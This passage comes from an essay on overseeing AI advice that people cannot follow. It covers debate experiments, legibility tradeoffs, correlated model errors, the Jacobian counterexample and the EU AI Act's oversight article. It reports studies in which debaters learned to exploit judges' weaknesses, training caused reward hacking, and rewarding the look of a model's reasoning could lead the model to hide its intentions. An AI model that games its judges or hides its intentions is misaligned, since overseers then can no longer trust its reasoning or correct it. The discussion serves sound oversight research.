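| People, after questioning one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people voting after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

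Debate clearly moved people toward the correct answers, but a single judge who had read a debate did only somewhat better than a coin toss. The gain looks large partly because these people started below 50% accuracy. The percentages match 53 correct answers out of 92 after a debate and 39 out of 80 after questioning one adviser, and a difference of that size could easily be chance. People who reported at least 75% confidence after the debate were right 74% of the time, so confidence was some guide to which verdicts to trust.

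Groups that voted did better than single judges, and discussion among the judges added nothing. This fits the earlier finding that people contribute more when they give their answers independently.

The single adviser can't improve people's accuracy on average if it argues for the false answer half the time and is equally persuasive either way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same observation about earlier experiments with this setup, in which judges did worse with one adviser than with a debate. When the judges were people, the adviser caused many of their errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. This setup is a useful test of how people cope with a dishonest adviser, but it doesn't test a system that is usually right and tries to help.

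Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the comparison fairer. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its answer to a weaker AI judge. In the debate version, a critic that was also stronger than the judge could then agree or disagree. The researchers tried five combinations of models and measured how well the judge recognised both right and wrong answers.

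In three combinations, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference. There the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge also checked less itself after reading the critic's objections, repeating them without testing them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues caution that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

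Debate can also provide the reward during training. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provided the first evidence that this leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training with an AI judge. In that experiment, one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues also cite a study of mathematical reasoning in which debate training raised accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

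These results suggest that debate would work for some Go moves but not others. A critic can expose a bad move by showing the reply that defeats it. With a move like move 37, whose benefit appears only much later, two strong debaters could agree on the likely continuation but disagree about who was better off at the end, and a weaker judge could not tell which debater was right. Debate would probably also have failed at move 79 of the fourth game, because AlphaGo still rated its position highly and a second copy used as a critic would probably have made the same mistake.

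### Choosing among chess advisers

Debaters know that they must disagree, but a person who consults several advisers usually has no guarantee that they will. Volunteers on the forum LessWrong used chess to study this problem. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a weak player faced the computer program Komodo 12 with three stronger human players as advisers. One adviser was honest, and the other two were trying to make the player lose. Someone else had assigned these roles at random and told only the advisers.

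The player can't just follow the majority, because the two dishonest advisers can outvote the honest one. Even a move that all three recommend may be bad. The player has to judge the arguments, but their skill is limited, which is why they need advice.

Choosing the right adviser most of the time may not be enough. If the player recognises the honest advice at 95% of moves, they would avoid every mistake in a 40-move game only about 13% of the time. Not every mistake loses a game, but in chess one bad move at the wrong moment often does. A person who has to approve each step of a long plan faces a similar problem.

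One game with volunteers is only an illustration, because the result depends heavily on the opponent's strength and on how well the particular advisers argue. Chess may also be harsher than most settings for advice, because most legal moves in a typical position are bad. In a cleaner test, weak players would choose one move in each of many positions where strong players agree on the answer. Researchers could count how often honest and dishonest advisers persuade them.

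### Visible reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of mistakes or bad intentions. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Visible reasoning can help with all three, provided it reflects how the model reached its decision.

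The report also examines how well oversight is likely to work as AI becomes more capable. Models' written reasoning would be less useful to overseers if models came to solve hard problems without it, or if it became a poorer guide to how they decide.

Either change would weaken the case for relying on monitoring instead of a method like MONA. Training a model to write more legible reasoning might not help. Kirchner and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may lower its performance and encourage it to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving the reasoning alone and training a second model to turn it into a clear justification.

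### How much performance legibility costs

Experiments with prover-verifier games seem to show that training for legibility reduces accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy in the original experiment as about 60% for the model trained in the game and 80% for the model trained only to be correct. In Kim and Lee's own version with smaller models, the game reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 22.3%.

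Even a loss of 20 percentage points in accuracy can be worth accepting. Suppose people can't check the more accurate model's answers, so they use all 100, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Suppose the legible model gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and people accept all the right answers and catch 36 of the wrong ones. They then use 20 fewer right answers, but also 16 fewer wrong ones. If rejecting an answer does no harm, the legible model is better whenever a wrong answer does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a right one does good.

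The loss may also be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues thought their estimate might be too pessimistic, because they had required the same text to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kim and Lee tested this by training one model, the solver, only to solve problems, and another, the *translator*, to rewrite the solver's solutions without changing the answers. Training rewarded the translator for making right answers convincing to a small verifier and penalized it for making wrong ones convincing. Accuracy with the translator was 56.9%, almost exactly the same as the solver's.

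That is good evidence that a model can keep its accuracy while another rewrites its solutions, but weaker evidence that people can easily check the rewritten solutions, because the researchers didn't test them on people. They also note that their ordinary game didn't let the prover work out the answer before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

How MONA affects performance depends on how good the reward is. When the reward was flawed, as in the programming experiment, the restriction made the agent better at the real task. If the reward is perfect, ordinary training can find every strategy that MONA would allow, as well as others, so MONA can at best match it.

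A translator helps most when an answer has a justification that someone can check once it is written, as in a school mathematics problem. It can't help as much with a move whose value depends on how well the program plays later, because even with a clear account of the plan, the reader still has to judge the final position. An overseer who insists on following everything therefore has to reject some good strategies of this kind.

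Go gives a rough idea of how much performance an AI could lose by staying within what its overseer can follow. AlphaGo would have lost almost nothing by replacing move 37 alone, but small losses add up over a whole game. Even in the better of his two wins against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo gave up about seven points, which is normally enough to decide a game between equal players. A program that could play only moves he approved of would probably give up fewer points than he does, because he would recognise some good moves that he would not have found. But it would still probably lose to an equally strong program without that restriction.

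## Acting on advice that one cannot follow: arguments and rules

If developers let an AI use strategies that people can't follow, someone will eventually have to decide whether to act on a plan that looks wrong but comes from a system with a good record. They won't be able to tell whether the plan is one of the system's best ideas or one of its mistakes. Should they go ahead, and who is responsible if it ends badly?

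### A duty to comply

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson imagines a military headquarters where an AI recommends plans and a commander decides whether to adopt them. He expects the most valuable plans to show "unpredictable brilliance", meaning that they work but experts can't see beforehand that they will. For example, the AI might recommend sending a tank into streets where an army would normally send infantry. Tanks are vulnerable to soldiers hiding in buildings, so the plan looks reckless. But the AI may have concluded from intelligence reports that there are hardly any enemy soldiers there, and that a tank can reach a crucial bridge before the enemy finishes fortifying it.

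Simpson thinks move 37 decided AlphaGo's second game, but analysis with modern engines doesn't support this. His argument requires only that experts mistook a good move for a bad one, which they did.

He argues that the commander can't judge such a plan on its merits because it breaks the rules she would use to judge it. She has only general information about the system's reliability. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the people who developed, tested and approved the system. If she uses it as they instructed and the plan fails, they are mainly responsible. Sometimes nobody will deserve blame, because the institution properly weighed the risk to innocent people against the expected benefits and was unlucky.

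Simpson compares the commander to the operator of a ship's defensive gun. Suppose a future version of the gun can hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds, but fires only while the operator holds down a button. The operator formally authorises every shot, but has no time to judge any of them. Blaming her for a wrong target would let the military shift its responsibility onto her. The commander has more time, so the comparison is weaker than Simpson suggests. Even if she can't follow the strategy, she can ask what the plan assumes or what the second-best plan would be.

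Simpson extends the argument to plans that look ordinary. Once the military has approved the system, a commander who follows it deserves neither blame for its failures nor praise for its victories. He expects the loss of heroic generals to deeply shock armed forces.

He also thinks she may have no right to refuse. Her job is to achieve the objective with as little risk as possible to her own personnel and to civilians. If the AI's plans do this better than hers, and the military knows it, she has a duty to comply. This argument is sound for someone who can't tell the good plans from the bad ones, because switching blindly between a better and a worse decision maker can't beat always using the better one, as the arithmetic of random reliance showed. But it is hard to know that the AI's plans are better.

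### What the record has to show

A good overall record can hide a bad record on baffling plans. Suppose a system recommended 100 plans in exercises and 92 succeeded. Ninety were conventional, of which 86 worked, and ten were baffling, of which six worked. A commander whose own plans would succeed 80% of the time in those ten situations should reject the baffling ones, even though the system's overall record is better than hers. Simpson says that the commander has only the system's general reliability to go on, but testers could tell her how often its baffling plans succeed.

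It would take many exercises to test whether a system's baffling plans can be trusted. If such plans fail one time in ten, the system would still get through 30 of them without a failure about 4% of the time. If one plan in ten is baffling, it takes about 300 exercises to see 30. Companies have a similar problem. *Learning to love the bot* (Kahn, 2019), a Fortune article about AI in the boardroom, quotes the business professor Brian Uzzi as saying that firms make too few major strategic decisions to train an algorithm well. They would also have too few to test one.

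Real operations provide even less evidence than exercises. Simpson points out that after following one plan, nobody can find out how the other would have gone. In an exercise, the organisers can at least run both.

Exercises also don't test a system against the real enemy. Simpson quotes the military saying that "the enemy has a vote", and notes that both sides change their methods quickly during a war. He uses this to show that commanders will always need some trust, but it also weakens the duty to comply. An enemy who knows that commanders must follow the system has a strong reason to deceive it, for instance by hiding infantry from its sensors in the streets where it would send a tank. A system's long record against opponents who weren't trying to exploit it is a poor guide to how it will do against one who is. Researchers discovered KataGo's weakness with encircled groups, for example,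 only when they trained a program to look for such weaknesses.

Finally, the system has to pursue the right goal. Simpson notes that designing AlphaGo to ignore its margin of victory hardly matters in Go, but that a similar choice would matter a great deal in real life. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of taking a town and would lose 200 lives, while another has an 89% chance and would lose 20. A system designed only to maximise the chance of success would recommend the first. The commander can see that she should refuse without understanding either plan. If the system does count lives, someone must have decided beforehand how many lives a percentage point is worth, and the commander may have good reason to disagree.

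The duty Simpson describes applies only if the AI's plan is better and the military knows it, so none of this refutes him. But those conditions are hard to meet. They are most likely to hold for frequent, similar decisions with measurable results, and least likely for a rare, decisive plan in a new war, where he expects unpredictable brilliance to be most valuable.

A commander who can't judge a plan's strategy can also check the facts behind it. Before sending the tank, she could ask a patrol whether there are soldiers in the buildings. Kahn asks how a board would tell move 37 from "a 737 crash", referring to two Boeing 737 Max airliners that crashed after their automated systems acted on faulty sensor data. The pilots had no easy way to tell that the data were wrong. Checking the data would not have helped anyone judge move 37, since every stone was in plain view, but outside games it would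 catch some of the most important errors.

### Who may refuse a better plan

Some writers on medical ethics object that following a program may damage patients' trust and exclude them from decisions about their own care, even if the program chooses treatments better than a doctor. Simpson accepts that this could justify limits on AI in medicine. Suppose a program recommends a treatment with a 93% chance of success, but nobody can say why it suits this patient, while the doctor can explain another treatment with a 90% chance. The patient may choose the second, because the patient bears the extra risk and can decide whether an explanation is worth it.

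Soldiers can't make that choice. They accept a high level of risk when they join, and then they have to follow orders. In return, their superiors must not expose them to more risk than the campaign requires. A commander who picked a worse plan because she could explain it would be putting her soldiers at unnecessary risk.

This contrast depends on who bears the risk, so it doesn't separate medicine neatly from war. A doctor who rejects the program's advice because *she* can't follow it is in the commander's position, unless the patient shares her preference. Simpson expects that if such programs outperform doctors, a doctor's responsibility may shrink to making sure that the program suits the case. Civilians in a war zone bear risks without having joined the armed forces. Simpson requires autonomous weapons to put non-combatants at less risk than they would face without the weapons, and at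 as little risk as the technology allows. It would be reasonable to ask the same of a system that plans attacks.

Understanding a plan can also make it more likely to succeed. Robert Seamans, another business professor in Kahn's article, says that managers who can't explain a decision won't get the support of the employees and investors they need to carry it out. Officers can give orders instead, but orders rarely cover everything that might happen. Subordinates who don't know what a plan is for will find it harder to adapt when something goes wrong, like the chess player who has accepted an engine's move and can't find the next one.

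### Agreement in place of explanation

In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill, a professor at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, look for a way to justify trust without explanations. They begin with an example from the American Civil War. In 1863, General Ulysses Grant cut his army off from its supplies and marched it deep into enemy territory to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected a disaster but followed orders, and the city fell. Sherman knew Grant and trusted him, and Hill and Blair ask what could justify similar trust in a machine.

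Hill and Blair doubt that explanations can solve the problem of advice that people cannot follow. In their view, the more original a plan is, the harder it will be to understand. An AI may also give a reassuring explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision, and officers at war would have no time to check it. They also cite a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which leaders slowed their decisions by questioning an AI's logic.

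Their alternative comes from the artillery, where a crew fires only if independent calculations of how to aim the gun agree closely enough. Similarly, several AIs with different algorithms or training data would work on a problem separately, and the commander would receive a plan only if the AIs agreed on it. Hill and Blair call this "calibration by consensus". When the AIs disagreed, people would investigate why, which is "calibration by disagreement".

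Agreement between AIs is worth more if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose two AIs answer 100 yes/no questions, such as whether a bridge will hold a tank, and each is right 90 times.

| Questions both get wrong | Questions on which they agree | Accuracy when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (unrelated errors) | 82 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 90 | 94.4% |
| 10 (identical errors) | 100 | 90.0% |

As their errors overlap more, the AIs agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A commander who saw only how often they agreed would find the last pair the most reassuring, although its second AI adds nothing.

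Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap for hundreds of language models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

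Using different suppliers helps only a little. In the first dataset, two models from the same company were an estimated 2 percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average were more than 13 points more likely to do so. In the second dataset, accuracy added 5 points, less than having the same developer (about 7) or the same basic architecture (about 8). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, using a measure that adjusts for chance agreement.

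Some of this overlap may come from the questions. Better models fail mainly on the hardest ones, where a particular wrong answer may seem especially plausible. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same mistake. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from plans. Still, both papers found that errors overlap more among the strongest models, which an army would want to use. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the overlap for each pair of models on questions with known answers. An army could do this more easily with questions about bridges than with questions about campaigns.

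The comparison with artillery has other weaknesses. Two crews using the same wrong map will agree and miss. Gunners correct their aim by seeing where the first shell lands, but a disagreement between two AIs gives no such feedback. If they disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be wrong, but the commander still has to work out which. Two different plans may both be good, just as several moves in Go may be about equally strong. It would be better to ask each AI to rate the other's plan than to wait for them to propose the same one.

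Requiring agreement may also block the best ideas. If AlphaGo could have played only moves that the other leading Go programs of 2016 agreed with, it would have played much worse, because those programs were far weaker. A consensus rule works best when the AIs are about equally strong and make different mistakes.

A second opinion still has some value. Suppose the commander follows the two AIs in the table when they agree, and otherwise uses her own judgment, which is right 70% of the time. If the AIs' errors are unrelated, she is right in 81 + 0.7 × 18 = 93.6 cases out of 100. If they share half their errors, she is right in 85 + 0.7 × 10 = 92, only slightly better than following one AI throughout. She can't do better by questioning the cases where both are wrong, because she can't tell them from the cases where both are right.

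### Proofs that can be checked without being understood

In mathematics, people can sometimes be certain that a machine is right without understanding its answer, and without relying on its track record or on a second machine.

The *Jacobian conjecture* was a famous open problem until July 2026. It concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a rule describes how the rule stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule can be reversed, so two different inputs never give the same output.

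On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a rule that breaks the conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his very casual post on X. He had found the rule with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. It turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

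2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone can check that two inputs give the same output. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term containing *x* or *y* disappears. The input (1, −3/2, 13/2) gives the same result. The third number in its output, for example, is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. It takes a little more algebra to show that the determinant is always −2.

Finding the rule was much harder. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, explains why brute force would probably have failed. The rule consists of three polynomials, and a general polynomial of the same degree has 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust. The determinant could have as many as 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to vanish.

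Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result on the day it was announced, using a *proof assistant* called Isabelle. Others did the same in Lean, the best-known proof assistant. These programs test every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. People still have to check that the statement being proved is the one they care about. That resembles checking whether a military system has the right goal, but a mathematical statement is usually much easier to write down exactly.

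Nobody knows a comparably short proof that a Go move such as move 37 is good. A proof that Black wins after the move would have to give Black an answer to every possible reply by White, at every turn until the game ends. With 250 options at each of White's next 50 turns, that comes to about 10^120 lines of play. A clever argument could cover many lines at once, but there may be none short enough to help, for the reasons from complexity theory mentioned at the start. Lean can check a proof that someone supplies, but nobody has one for move 37. KataGo, a very good player, rates the move highly, which is strong evidence that the move is good, but one still has to decide how far to trust KataGo.

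Military and medical plans are even harder to prove correct, because they depend on facts about an enemy or a patient. A proof assistant could show that a plan works if its assumptions are true, but someone would still have to find out whether they are.

### Why mathematicians still want to understand

Mathematicians knew that the counterexample was correct but not why it existed. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation. They found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the rule, but left explaining the coefficients as an open problem.

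The post on What's new explains more of the rule. It rebuilds the rule by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which is why three inputs of the original rule give the same output. The post verifies by calculation that part of the construction works, but can't fully explain why in geometric terms.

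Such an explanation also helps with the two-dimensional case of the conjecture, which remains open. Someone who understands where the counterexample came from can start to work out whether a similar trick could work there, which checking the arithmetic alone would not allow.

In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a broader case for understanding. In their declaration, published by Tao (2026) in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields. As 刘 (2026) reports in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”*, the medallists see solving problems as a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for it. A solution used to be a good sign that someone had found a new idea, which others could then simplify and teach. They argue that if AI companies compete to settle as many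 questions as possible, the number of solved problems may stop tracking what mathematicians want. They also worry that students will lose the training they get from working on problems. They don't reject AI, and say it could deepen understanding.

Others had made this argument earlier. In June 2026 the Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands, set out shared principles for AI in mathematics. Universiteit Leiden (2026) presents it under the heading that mathematics is rooted in human understanding.

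In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the objections in the medallists' declaration "will not age well". He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. It may likewise take many people to interpret what an AI produces. This is a fair point about individuals, but the people who wrote each part of the older proof presumably understood it, while there may be nobody to ask about an AI's proof.

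STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has turned the concern into rules for its 2027 meeting. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets authors solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions after their talks, and a conference is supposed to help people learn from one another. Authors may use AI, but the *Call for Papers* makes the human authors responsible for the work and requires them to disclose any substantial use. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains it. The *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

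A video is a weak test of understanding, because AI may help prepare the slides and an author can rehearse a script. Questions that the author hasn't seen would be a better test, but they would take much more work with well over a thousand papers. The committee describes the rules as experiments.

These arguments apply only partly to other kinds of advice. Understanding is the purpose of much of mathematics, but a patient mainly wants to recover. An engineer who needs to know whether a formula is correct can rely on a checked proof without understanding it. Understanding matters to people who must build on the answer, and to overseers, who must recognise when the next answer is different.

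### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. (It exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to Simpson's commander.) According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

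- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

No developer has to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. The article will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring or education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the amendment is in force. Systems in use before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly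 afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

A person who can only accept or refuse a recommendation may satisfy Article 14. They have the power to override the system, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) treats as the core of the requirement. They could also know what the system can and can't do without understanding each recommendation. A commander with a detailed record of where the AI succeeds and fails, for example, would know this.

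The duty to interpret the output is less clear. It could mean knowing what the system recommends or knowing why. The article refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available", which suggests that it doesn't require more explanation than current methods can give. Gaube and colleagues go further and say that effective oversight may require explanations and information about uncertainty.

Monitoring for anomalies is the hardest part for such a person. A strange recommendation may be a malfunction or an excellent idea, and someone who can't tell which can't detect this kind of malfunction. Under the article, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose two of every 100 recommendations are harmful, and the overseer refuses ten at random. On average this stops 0.2 harmful recommendations and 9.8 good ones, or 49 good ones for each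 harmful one. Refusing more at random would not improve the ratio. It is hard to call this effective oversight, even though the overseer has used their power to override.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) supports this reading. It contrasts Article 14 with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means and so seems to require a person in each decision. A person can approve every decision and still not provide effective oversight, while someone who watches the whole system and steps in occasionally may protect people better. By this standard, overseers don't have to follow every strategy as long as they can notice when something is wrong, perhaps by checking the data, comparing results with expectations, or recognising that a recommendation would violate someone's rights. Someone who can do none of these things, and can only say yes or no, probably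 falls short. No court can settle the question until the article applies.

Even if the law were clear, it might be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that authorities will struggle to enforce the duty to make overseers aware of over-reliance, and that by focusing on developers, the Act neglects the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act gives the organisations that use AI systems few duties to put oversight into practice. It adds that Article 14 assumes a degree of control that is hard to achieve over AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves.

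For one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act bars the user from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing and border control. People are able to make this check because they can compare two faces themselves. But if both confirmers have already seen the system's answer, their errors may be related, and the second confirmation will then add less than it seems to.

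For a long plan, the requirement to stop in a safe state may be the hardest to meet. A stop button works well for a program that assesses one job application at a time. But if Grant's superiors had lost confidence and ordered him to halt halfway to Vicksburg, his army would have been between two enemy forces with no supply line. An overseer who may have to stop such a plan needs to know, before approving the first step, at which points stopping will be safe.
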